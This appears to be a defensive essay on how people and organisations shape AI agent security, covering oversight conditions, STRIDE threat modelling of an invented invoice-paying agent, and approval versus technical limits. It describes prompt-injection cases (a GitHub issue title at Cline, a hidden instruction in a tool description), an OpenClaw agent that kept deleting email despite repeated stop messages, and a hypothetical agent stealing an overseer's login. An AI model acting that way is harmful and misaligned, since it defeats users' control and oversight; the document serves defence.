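# People and Organisations in the Security of AI Deployments

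## How people and organisations affect the security of an AI system

An AI deployment is an AI model used in a particular setting, such as a chatbot that answers a bank's customers or a coding assistant with access to a company's servers. Its security depends on people as well as software. People decide what the system may access and switch it off when necessary, though they may discover too late that they can't. They also catch errors and intrusions that the software misses. But people get tired and reuse passwords, so an attacker who cannot break the software may find it easier to exploit them.

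The technical side of an AI system has several layers. The model, at the centre, takes in text and produces text. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness around it as the software and configuration through which a language model receives context, uses tools, keeps its place in a task and affects things outside itself. The tools, which might include a mail account or a command line, act on an environment of files and networks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its policy post *Trustworthy agents* that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an over-permissive tool or an exposed environment.

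People affect every one of these layers. An administrator configures the harness, a manager decides which accounts the system may use, and both work under company policy, contracts and the law. A description of a deployment is incomplete without these people and rules, because someone with a legitimate password can undo the deployment's safeguards.

### Agents and the controls on them

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands or sending payments. A chatbot that only drafts email replies is not an agent, but one that also sends them is. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes agents as directing their own processes and tool use with minimal human input. Errors are therefore more dangerous in an agent, because its actions may take effect without a person checking them first,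 as they would a draft. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on its owner's computer. Krebs on Security (2026) observes that it is most useful when it has complete access to the owner's digital life. Complete access also allows it to do the most damage.

A company that lets an agent tidy a shared mailbox could have it send an approval request, a message that halts the agent until a reviewer (the person who approves, refuses or corrects its actions) allows or refuses one action or one plan. The company could also install an automatic check, which is software, often a second AI model, that allows or blocks an action without asking anyone. Or it could impose a technical limit, a restriction that holds whatever anyone decides at the time, such as giving the agent an account that can read and label mail but not delete it. Isolation is also a technical limit. James Wilson,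 an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs he would not be comfortable running such agents without measures like a virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from the real one) and an isolated network with strict firewall rules.

Anthropic's engineers describe capping an agent's "blast radius", the most damage it could do, through human supervision and through control over the agent's environment. Technical limits remove actions that the task never needs, while human reviewers judge necessary actions that could still go wrong.

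People and organisations both matter because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. The attack works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it must process as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words the model should obey.

Cline, an AI coding assistant, suffered such an attack in January 2026. According to the security firm grith.ai, whose account Krebs relays, Cline used an AI system to sort incoming reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and any GitHub user could start the system by filing a report. On 28 January an attacker filed one with a title that resembled a performance complaint but contained an instruction to install a software package. The attacker then exploited several further weaknesses to get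 a malicious package into an official Cline update. As a result, thousands of computers ran OpenClaw with full system access and without their owners' consent. The instruction in the title could take effect only because somebody had let strangers start the AI system.

Data theft is a common result of prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb is that an agent is vulnerable to such theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A technical limit that removes any one of these prevents this kind of theft, even if the injected instruction gets through.

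### Three routes of human influence

People influence a deployed system by approving its actions, giving feedback on its behaviour, and governing it, which covers granting access, deciding whether to release the system, and halting it.

A reviewer who reads an approval request can refuse a payment to an unknown account before any money moves. But approval fails when every step looks harmless by itself. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a hypothetical record of forty-seven approvals from which a reader could not tell where the steps lead.

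User feedback means the ratings, comments and usage data that a developer may use to judge or retrain a model. It can expose faults that no test covered, and *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists direct user reports among the important signals for oversight staff. But anyone who can send feedback can falsify it, and a developer who retrains on false feedback may teach the model what a hostile group wanted.

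Governing an AI system protects it when the organisation withholds permissions that the task does not need, or stops the system after a credible warning. Governing fails when the person with the authority to stop the system hesitates or gives in to a superior. It also fails when an attacker steals the login of someone with privileged access, which is the power to change a system, its instructions, its data or its safeguards.

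The ways people affect an AI system's security depend on one another. A reviewer can refuse only the requests that reach the review screen, and whoever configured the harness decided which ones do. Feedback comes after a failure, so it can prevent the next one only if someone with authority over the system reads it and acts on it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Human oversight of an AI system is not always effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They define oversight as effective if and only if the overseer has knowledge of the system, power to intervene, control over his or her own actions, and fitting intentions.

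Knowledge, which Sterz and colleagues call "epistemic access", means understanding well enough, though not perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would cause. Power to intervene, which they call "causal power", means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks this power, as does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that malfunctions or raising objections that everyone in the workplace ignores.

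Control over one's own actions means that the overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep takes away this control, and boredom can too. For example, monitoring a fleet of self-driving cars may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overturns high rankings for applicants of colour may meet every other condition, and meeting them makes the harm worse. In a less extreme case, a personnel manager who must both hire the strongest candidates and check that the hiring software is fair might find that the two duties conflict.

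On this account, moral responsibility requires knowledge, power and self-control, and having all three is enough. A reviewer who has no working way to refuse is therefore not responsible for what the system does, even if the employer's job description says otherwise.

Article 14(4) of the European Union's AI Act, in the 2024 text that Sterz and colleagues examined, calls for overseers of high-risk systems to be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and halt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure. The Act regulates conduct and contains little that directly addresses overseers' intentions. Employers have some influence over those intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, although designers may not prevent ill will.

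Critics doubt that human oversight of AI can work. Organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to outperform human experts, and then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed and reply that nobody can settle the dispute without first defining "effective". That seems right, but their own definition requires "sufficient" knowledge and power without setting a threshold, because they argue that a factory robot and an admissions tool need different amounts. The definition is a good list of questions to ask about a reviewer, but organisations have to answer them through testing.

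### The deleted inbox

An incident from February 2026 shows how an overseer can be unable to intervene and not know it. Summer Yue directs alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. According to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Fortune, she tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox before using it on her real one. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

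The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software compresses the earlier part of a long session because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Yue said the compression dropped her instruction. The agent kept tidying and began deleting mail.

Willison (2026) reproduces a post by Meta's AI alignment director about an OpenClaw agent deleting email from her inbox, and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing deletion commands. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it and, according to *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware), kill the processes by hand.

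Yue could see the deletions, was thinking clearly and badly wanted them to stop. From her phone, she could only type instructions, which looked like a way to stop the deletions, but the ones she typed did not work. She could stop the deletions from the Mac mini.

Yue also did not know, until commenters told her, that OpenClaw had a built-in response to a plain "stop". According to its release notes, a test version numbered 24 February, the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the recognised stop commands (OpenClaw, 2026). Two of her three messages match these phrases, but the notes do not mention her, so the connection is a guess. Her other message is not on the list, which someone in a panic is unlikely to know, and the software still recognises a stop phrase only when it is the whole message.

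The first safeguard, the instruction "Don't action until I tell you to", was also weak because it worked only as long as it remained in the conversation. An approval request built into the harness would have halted the agent whether or not the instruction remained, and the agent could not have deleted mail from an account that lacked delete permission. After the incident, the agent copied the rule into a memory file, which survives compaction. However, the file is still only text for a model to read, and it does not change the account's permissions.

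Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete them. The explanation of the cause comes from Yue herself, who was not certain of it. She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find but thought she might have missed one.

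Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, discussed the case at an industry congress in March. She used the phrase "accountability laundering" for companies' habit of blaming the algorithm when something goes wrong. A company can make much the same excuse by blaming a human reviewer who had no working stop control.

### Inattention, accident and attack

Most reviewers who let something dangerous through have a working refuse button but don't press it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Reliable systems can cause it. Sterz and colleagues point out that turning to other tasks is a rational use of attention when a system is nearly always right, and a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists have called "learned carelessness". Yue described something similar when she admitted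 that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that follows from many similar approval requests. It can affect even a reviewer who does not trust the agent at all. By the sixtieth request to run a harmless command, the reviewer approves it before reading to the end. To counter automation bias, Sterz and colleagues suggest that people form their own view of a case before they see the machine's. This guards against undue influence but slows each decision, so it may not help a tired reviewer, who needs fewer decisions. Requiring a written report for every override can also backfire, because a reviewer may let an action pass when their suspicion is too vague to justify easily.

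A reviewer who approves an agent's requests without reading them will let through both accidents and attacks. Accidents are harms that nobody intended, like the deletions in Yue's inbox, while attacks involve an adversary, as at Cline. A deletion that an agent requests by mistake may look identical to one prompted by a hostile email. Readers of Yue's posts pointed out that a message in her inbox could have carried a prompt injection and opened her linked services to an attacker.

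Each of the four conditions can fail by accident or through hostile action. The accidental causes below follow Sterz and colleagues. The hostile ones come from Ditz and colleagues' threat model, a structured account of what needs protection and how someone might attack it.

| Condition | Accidental failure | Hostile failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | The system works so well that the reviewer stops checking | Prompt injection or tampering with training data changes the system's behaviour unnoticed |
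| Power to intervene | The stop button malfunctions | A flood of network traffic cuts the staff off from the system |
| Control over one's own actions | Exhaustion or boredom sets in | Someone threatens the reviewer, or acts under the reviewer's stolen login |
| Fitting intentions | A second duty conflicts with oversight | Someone bribes the reviewer |

Attacks are harder to plan for than accidents because attackers adapt. A reviewer who catches nine in ten dangerous requests prevents most accidental harm, but an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. The attacker can also wait until the end of a night shift or send many harmless requests first to tire the reviewer.

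An AI agent can also be the adversary. Ditz and colleagues consider an agent that pursues aims its owners never gave it and uses badly secured tools to obtain an overseer's login. The case comes from an abstract model of oversight, not a reported incident. An agent with that login could act as its own overseer, and even an alert reviewer would not help because no request would reach them.

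## Mapping who can change, approve or halt the system

An organisation needs a list of its overseers before it can protect them, and job titles are a poor guide to who belongs on it. Threat modelling is the usual way to draw up this list. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the software security organisation OWASP, describes threat modelling as a repeatable process in which a team asks what it is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it and whether it has done the job well enough.

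Ditz and colleagues, who work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two German research institutions, applied this process to human oversight. They start by drawing a diagram of who sends what to whom. They then mark where privileges change, list the entry points and the things worth protecting, look for threats, and assign countermeasures.

A hypothetical wholesaler uses an AI agent to read the invoices that suppliers email. The agent proposes payments, and when a supplier writes that it has changed banks, the agent proposes updating the bank details in the supplier's record. A clerk must approve each proposal. Other staff rate the agent's answers to questions such as whether an invoice is overdue, and the developer uses the ratings to retrain the model. A manager edits the agent's standing instructions, an administrator controls its accounts and tools, and twice a year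 an outside tester tries to trick a copy of it.

Changes to bank details are the most dangerous part, because a wrong account number diverts every later payment to that supplier until somebody notices, while a single wrong payment loses only one sum.

### Drawing the flows

Ditz and colleagues draw a data-flow diagram, in which boxes stand for people and systems and arrows for what passes between them. The six boxes are the users, the AI system, the oversight staff, the software those staff work with, their superiors, and an external advisory board. Users send requests to the AI system and receive its output. The oversight staff also receive output and can intervene. They report to their superiors, who send back instructions, and the board gives them guidance.

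Another arrow runs directly from users to oversight staff. Ditz and colleagues give the example of a clinic where an AI system helps doctors diagnose eye disease from retinal scans. The arrow represents the consultation, in which something the patient says may reveal that the system is wrong.

A real deployment rarely fits the six boxes exactly. In the clinic, the "superior" is two people, a medical director and a business director. At the wholesaler, suppliers count as users because the agent reads their emails, even though they have no login. The manager needs an arrow straight to the agent, whereas the general diagram connects superiors only with the oversight staff. The administrator and the developer need their own boxes.

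*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, offers a way to check the map for missing arrows. It defines a trust boundary as any point where content, authority or stored state moves between parties with different privileges or degrees of trust. Its list of stakeholders includes the people who maintain an agent's tools, those who run the registries where developers find such tools, and those whose data the agent handles.

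The wholesaler's map should include the maintainer of every outside tool, who is easy to forget, and the person who approved the tool. Microsoft (2026) describes a finance team whose invoice agent used an outside tool to check bank details. The team's service owner approved the tool without a separate security review. A later update to the tool's description, which the agent reads to decide how to use the tool, added a hidden instruction to send out a summary of unpaid invoices. The analyst who used the agent saw a normal answer. Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and names no victim, but it reports that the underlying techniques were used against business agents in 2026.

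### Privileges, entry points and assets

The next step is to mark where privileges change. Ditz and colleagues count the right to intervene as a privilege, along with the right to read or change data. They distinguish five levels, which rise from the advisory board, with no privileges inside the system, through the users, the AI system and the oversight staff to the superiors.

An arrow that joins two levels deserves attention because someone with little power may be able to gain more through it. OWASP describes a "confused deputy", an agent that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. A supplier cannot open the wholesaler's payment records, but the agent reads the supplier's email and can propose changes to those records.

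People can have more influence than their formal privileges suggest. The advisory board ranks lowest in the general model, but in the clinic such a board may issue binding guidelines on diagnosis and treatment. Anyone who could forge or sway those guidelines could affect many patients without logging in to any system.

Entry points are the places where someone can begin to affect the system. The general model has three: the users' login, the oversight staff's login, and superiors' access. The clinic also has some that a software team might miss. Patients can affect the system through the scanner, which takes in whatever they put in front of it, and a visitor may be left alone with the consulting-room computer. The wholesaler's entry points include the invoice mailbox, the rating form, the file of instructions, the administrator's console and the tester's account. Ditz and colleagues also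 list exit points, through which information can leave, such as the AI system's output and reports to management.

Assets are whatever needs protection. Some are concrete, such as the logins overseers use and the personal data they need to judge a case. Others are properties of the system, including the three that security specialists traditionally protect: confidentiality, integrity (data and functions remain correct) and availability. Because overseers can fulfil their duties only if their oversight is effective, Ditz and colleagues add the four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, power to intervene, self-control and fitting intentions.

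Listing people's intentions as assets helps a team find threats it would otherwise miss. Suppose a fraudster pays a clerk to approve a false invoice. The clerk uses a genuine login, no file leaks and the software runs normally. A team that thinks only about keeping intruders out could easily overlook this case. If it lists the clerk's intentions as an asset, it also has to consider what might corrupt them.

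### The wholesaler's people

With the diagram and the lists complete, the wholesaler can describe each person's position.

| Person | What they can change | What they see | How someone or something could mislead or overload them | What they can halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Whether a payment or a change of bank details goes ahead | The proposal and the agent's summary, with the original email one click away | A forged email that the agent summarises as routine; hundreds of requests at the end of the month | One proposal at a time |
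| Rater | Later versions of the model, through ratings | A question and the agent's answer, but not what the agent did next | A fluent answer that is wrong; a daily quota | Nothing |
| Manager | The standing instructions, including which invoices the agent treats as urgent | Monthly totals and complaints about late payment | A false message from a director; pressure to speed things up | Nothing directly, but can ask the administrator to stop the agent |
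| Administrator | Accounts, permissions, tools, and which actions need approval | Technical logs, but not whether an invoice is plausible | A caller posing as technical support; too many alerts | The whole agent, by disabling its account |
| Outside tester | Nothing in the live system, provided that the test copy is separate | Weaknesses in the test copy | A copy that differs from the live system; too little time | Only the tests |

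The clerks in the table are most likely to notice a fraud, but only the administrator can stop the agent. A clerk who sees four suspicious changes of bank details in an hour can refuse all four, but the agent will keep proposing more. The administrator may see nothing wrong in the logs. If the administrator is on holiday, nobody in the table can halt the agent.

The last column should contain only what somebody has tried. Summer Yue, whose agent deleted her email, mistakenly believed she could stop it from her phone. On a quiet afternoon, the wholesaler could ask the administrator to disable the agent and time the whole process, including how long a clerk needs to reach the administrator.

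The table also doesn't show a conflict of interest that Ditz and colleagues call "role duality", in which one person both uses an AI system and oversees it. Their clinic's doctors rely on the system's suggestions and are also supposed to catch its errors, so a doctor who has accepted a bad suggestion may stay quiet about the fault to hide the mistake. The wholesaler's clerks are in the same position, since a clerk who approved a false account number in March has a reason not to query it in April. Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, with power spread between parties, so the wholesaler might have someone else recheck a sample of past approvals.

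### Looking for threats with STRIDE

Ditz and colleagues search for threats with STRIDE, a mnemonic for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *The Threats To Our Products*, a 1999 Microsoft memo, recommended that all the company's product teams use it during design. Microsoft had previously asked staff to brainstorm threats and found that they did much better with some structure. The six types were devised for software, but each has a version that involves people.

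Spoofing means posing as someone else. A caller who claims to be from technical support and gets a clerk's password can approve payments as that clerk.

Tampering means changing something without authority. An employee who is not supposed to edit the agent's instructions might add a line telling it to treat one supplier's invoices as already checked. This changes the agent's behaviour without changing its code.

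Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) defines repudiation as the ability to disown an action. If three clerks share a login, each can deny having approved a fraudulent payment. Ditz and colleagues use the term more broadly, for forbidden operations that exploit poor tracking, including those by overseers who act under bribes or threats and then alter the logs. Separate logins would show which clerk approved the payment, but an overseer who can edit the log can still hide what happened.

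Information disclosure means showing information to someone who has no right to see it. The outside tester's report on which forged invoices got past the clerks would be very useful to a fraudster, and the manager might forward it to many people in the company.

Denial of service means blocking or degrading a service, and an attacker can do this to a person as well as to a network. A stream of small, odd-looking invoices could create so many approval requests that the wholesaler's clerks have no time for the important one. OWASP treats this as a separate threat called "Overwhelming Human in the Loop".

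Elevation of privilege means gaining powers one should not have. A clerk who stands in for the administrator during a holiday may keep the administrator's rights for years. Ditz and colleagues point out that an AI system that gained privileges similar to its overseers' could override their interventions.

STRIDE does not cover every way of misleading a reviewer. OWASP's list of the main risks for agents includes "human–agent trust exploitation", which Microsoft summarises as abusing trust and authority bias to get unsafe approvals or extract sensitive information. Suppose the agent misreads an email and writes a confident summary, and the clerk believes it. Nobody has impersonated anyone or changed anything without authority, so a team using only the STRIDE types could miss this case. The team would find it by asking what could damage the clerk's knowledge of the system. The wholesaler should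 therefore check its table against both the STRIDE types and the four conditions, in separate passes.

### Assigning countermeasures

Ditz and colleagues suggest defences for each STRIDE type, drawn from six groups: intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about the system's components, training for oversight staff, and red teaming, in which an independent group imitates attackers. For instance, they recommend encryption, intrusion detection and training staff to recognise manipulation as defences against spoofing. For elevation of privilege, they recommend red teaming and transparency.

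They describe the list as a minimal set, and it covers little about how to design the reviewers' work. None of the six groups would reduce the number of requests that the wholesaler's clerks face. OWASP's guide is more useful here. Its recommendations include limiting how many notifications an AI system may send and spreading reviews among several people, though OWASP does not report how well these measures work.

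Ditz and colleagues propose more specific measures for the clinic, such as having the equipment accept only registered external devices and never leaving patients unattended with it. The wholesaler can give each clerk a separate login, make temporary administrator rights expire automatically and restrict the tester's report to named readers. Each measure needs an owner, because otherwise the manager may assume that the administrator removes old accounts while the administrator waits for the manager to ask.

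### How far to trust the method

The method's main strength is that it makes a team examine every box and arrow, including dull ones like the rating form. It also applies to both a clinic and a wholesaler. But Ditz and colleagues developed it for an abstract system and an illustrative clinic, and they report no trial on a live deployment. It remains unknown whether teams that use it find more of the important threats or have fewer incidents.

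*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with the car industry, compared a team that used STRIDE with a team that used a variant designed to focus people on fewer threats. The STRIDE team recorded 27 threats and the other team 13, none of them incorrect. But the researchers judged that 15 of the STRIDE team's threats contained too little information, because the team had not identified an attack scenario or a weakness, which left it with 12 usable threats.

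With one team on each side, the difference may be due to the people involved. The result still casts doubt on Microsoft's 2012 claim that the list of threats follows automatically once a team knows the elements of its system. Knowing the elements automatically produces only headings, such as "spoofing of clerk". The team must still work out threats that someone can assess and prevent, such as "a caller obtains a clerk's password and approves a false change of bank details that evening".

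*Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) reviews several studies of threat modelling. One identified 21 challenges to adopting Microsoft's approach. Another, with 25 practitioners, examined what happened when an organisation new to threat modelling tried a different method. Such studies help show whether people can use these methods, but they do not test the map of who can change, approve or halt the system.

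Two teams might also map the same deployment quite differently. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) complain in *Keeping an eye on AI* that oversight architectures are not well defined. One way to check a diagram is to have a second person draw it independently and then compare the two versions.

Ditz and colleagues also concentrate on oversight while a system is running. They consider poisoned training data, but their diagram has no arrow from users' ratings back to the model and no box for the person who decides whether a new version is ready, so the wholesaler has to add both.

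For the ratings, it draws arrows from the rater to a store of ratings, from the store to the developer, and from the developer to the next version of the model. It then asks who can write to the store, who inspects the ratings before training, and who can discard a suspicious batch. The power to discard a batch matters because the raters can't halt anything, and because a bad rating does no harm until the model is retrained, which leaves time to catch it if someone is assigned to do so.

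For releases, the wholesaler adds a box for whoever approves a new version. Arrows into the box show the test results, the outside tester's report and requests from colleagues who want the new version soon. The test results become an asset, since anyone who can edit the summary can influence the decision. The approver's ability to refuse is also an asset. While drawing this box, the wholesaler may also find that the administrator can install a new version without asking anyone, which the table above did not mention.

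### Ranking the entries

Mapping even a small deployment can reveal dozens of threats, and Ditz and colleagues do not rank the ones they list. They advise practitioners to estimate how easily someone could exploit each weakness and how much damage would result. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a framework for generative AI, includes a matrix of risk scores. Its users treat scores above 20 as critical and use the scores to choose defences. However, the two testing tools it prescribes probe AI models, so they would not show whether a clerk can spot a forged email.

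The wholesaler could score each threat's likelihood and damage from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores. The wholesaler and these scores are invented.

| Threat | Likelihood | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves false bank details from a forged email | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| A caller obtains the administrator's login | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The manager, under pressure over late payments, deletes an instruction to flag unusual invoices | 3 | 3 | 9 |
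| Raters prefer confident answers, and the retrained model stops mentioning its doubts | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| An outside tool's maintainer changes what the agent does | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Someone uses the tester's old account on the test copy | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The wholesaler can estimate the likelihood of accidents from its own records, such as how often clerks have had to reverse an approval. Past frequency is a weaker guide to attacks, since an attacker may choose a route because nobody has used it before. For attacks, ease of exploitation, which Ditz and colleagues recommend, is a more practical measure. The team can ask how many people an attacker would have to deceive and whether the attacker would need a login first. The forged email scores high because anyone can write to the invoice mailbox and an attacker would have to deceive only one clerk to change the supplier's record.

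Multiplying likelihood by damage is crude because a threat with a likelihood of 1 and a damage of 5 gets the same score as a nuisance that happens every week. On the wholesaler's scale, only a threat with the highest score for both would exceed the critical level in *STRIDE-AI*, so the stolen administrator login would fall well below it. Yet someone with that login could change which actions need approval and bypass the clerks. The wholesaler should therefore deal with every threat that scores 5 for damage, whatever its total.

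Scoring threats separately also misses how they combine. For example, if raters reward confident answers, the model is more likely to sound confident, and a clerk is then more likely to believe its summary of a forged email. To find these links, the team can take the highest-scoring threat and ask which of the others would make it easier.

The map and its scores are valid only for the system the team examined. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the service owner approved one version of a tool, but the agent later followed the description of a different version. Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as rigorously as changes to an agent's own instructions. The wholesaler should also revisit the relevant rows when it changes a permission or retrains the model, and when someone changes jobs.

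## Dividing decisions between technical limits and human approval

The invented wholesaler makes a clerk approve every proposal from its invoice agent, so a routine payment gets the same treatment as a far more dangerous change of bank details. An organisation can instead decide for each action whether to forbid it, confine it, check it automatically, ask a person about it, or let it go ahead and review it afterwards.

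Much of the public evidence about these treatments comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It applies only partly to other deployments. A programmer has usually given the agent its task and can often undo its mistakes, but an accounts clerk may not have assigned the task and may be unable to undo a mistake.

### Five treatments

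Forbidding an action means making it impossible for the agent, by withholding a permission or adding a rule that blocks it. A ban works without anyone monitoring the agent. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban recursive deletes, which erase a folder and everything inside it, as Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website. But a ban also blocks the occasional legitimate use, so it best suits actions the task never needs.

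The ban has to be a software setting, because compaction can remove an instruction typed into the conversation. Summer Yue believed this had happened to hers. Anthropic recommends a blocking rule for a hard guarantee.

Confining an action means letting the agent perform it only where the action can do little damage. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, for Claude Code. The sandbox restricts access to both files and the network. Anthropic explains that both restrictions are needed because a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out sensitive files, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that passwords and other credentials kept out of the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the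 model.

Confinement also saves people's attention. Anthropic reports 84% fewer approval requests after it added the sandbox, according to InfoQ (2026). However, a sandbox requires maintenance because somebody must configure each new capability, and a task that needs the wider network breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't contain an action whose purpose is to affect the outside world, such as a payment, although a cap on the amount can limit the loss.

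An automatic check suits actions that are too numerous for people to review and too varied for a fixed rule to cover. It avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but it makes mistakes. Before Anthropic released its own check, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

Asking a person makes sense when the decision depends on something outside the system. A clerk can telephone a supplier, or remember that its owner retired last year. But people are slow and expensive, and asking for approval is useless if the reviewer has no way to judge the request. Zhou still reads each code review the agent writes for a colleague before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, configured Claude Code so that the automatic check does not approve emails or chat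 messages to other people.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards disrupts work the least, because the agent never waits and the reviewer sees a finished result. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which the agent edits project files freely and the programmer reads the changes later. This works only if somebody reads the changes while they can still undo any damage.

### Sorting the actions

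*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, proposes that banks weigh customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. A simpler version uses three measures. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action before the harm is complete. Reach is how many people, records or systems the action affects, especially outside the organisation. Value at risk is the largest loss one mistake could cause, including its later effects.

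The wholesaler could sort its agent's actions as follows:

1. List the actions finely enough that one treatment fits each. "Use the accounting system" is too broad, because it covers both reading a balance and changing an account number.
2. Forbid every action that the task does not need.
3. Confine the remaining actions as far as the task allows, whichever other treatment they get.
4. Let an action run, and review a sample later, if it is easy to undo, stays inside the company and puts little at risk.
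5. Ask a person if one mistake could cause a serious loss that nobody can reverse in time. If the person could not get the evidence to judge the request, redesign the action or forbid it.
6. Give the rest to an automatic check.
7. Count the requests that will reach people. If there are more than they can examine properly, return to the second step and narrow what the agent may do.

Applied to the wholesaler, the procedure might produce this table.

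| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Value at risk | Main treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a supplier's record | Only from a backup | All that supplier's invoices | High | Forbid |
| Open an attachment and extract the figures | Easy, if the workspace is disposable | The agent's workspace | Low, if isolated | Confine |
| Pay an invoice that matches an order, to the account on record | Usually possible through a later credit | One supplier | Up to a fixed limit | Check automatically |
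| Change a supplier's bank details | Difficult once money has left | Every later payment to that supplier | High | Ask a person |
| Label and file an email | Easy | One mailbox | Low | Review afterwards |

The same tool can belong in several rows. A payment of £90 and one of £90,000 use the same function, so the software must check the amount and account number as well as the tool's name. It must also limit the daily total, or an agent could make a hundred payments just below the single-payment limit.

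Dividing decisions between technical limits and human approval may leave people with fewer to make than they expect. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that most agent actions are low-risk and reversible, and that only a tiny fraction, such as messages to outsiders, are irreversible. However, software engineering dominates that data, and an agent that pays suppliers will have a larger share of actions that are hard to reverse.

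### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to perform a single action. They rejected 39% of its plans, which describe a whole piece of work before the agent starts. Anthropic suggests that many users approve single actions by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

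Many users had also chosen to see fewer approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission, a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with requests switched off.

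People can easily accumulate such permissions. The example request in Anthropic's documentation offers "don't ask again" for similar commands beside a plain "yes". The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and experienced users granted more autonomy. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that people still received, not those they had approved in advance.

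None of these figures measures how well people detect danger. A rejection rate mixes correct refusals with unnecessary ones. If *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

rejection rate = *d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. One reviewer refuses all 10 and 20 safe requests. Another approves all 10 and refuses 30 safe ones. Both have a rejection rate of 3%, but the first has a miss rate of zero and the second has one of 100%. To tell them apart, someone has to know beforehand which requests are dangerous, as Anthropic did when it planted a dangerous request in each session of an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

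The same problem affects the 39% rejection rate for plans. A programmer who receives a plan can approve it or tell the agent what to change, and a request for changes counts as a rejection. Many rejections may have been about a design the programmer disliked rather than a danger. The rate does suggest that people read plans, because someone approving by reflex would not send back two in five.

### Asking about plans

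People are also more likely to know enough to judge a plan than a single command. In another study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. A programmer who can't tell whether an obscure command is safe may still notice that a plan involves the wrong database. The plan also shows what the steps will do together, which the person in Huang's hypothetical could not see from forty-seven separate approvals.

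An agent may depart from an approved plan or discover halfway through that it needs something else. Approving a plan can also remove later human checks. In Claude Code, the first option offered for approving a plan normally leaves the automatic check to review the remaining work, and the programmer has to choose another option to review each edit.

Approval of a plan is more reliable when software enforces the plan's terms. For example, the wholesaler's agent could submit Friday's payments as one list with suppliers, amounts and account numbers. Once a clerk approved the list, the payment system would accept only those payments. If the agent then tried to pay a different account, the payment would fail even if the clerk didn't notice the discrepancy.

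Changes of bank details don't belong on such a list. Each depends on its own evidence, and a forged one could easily go unnoticed among 39 genuine ones. The clerk should approve each change separately.

### Claude Code's automatic check

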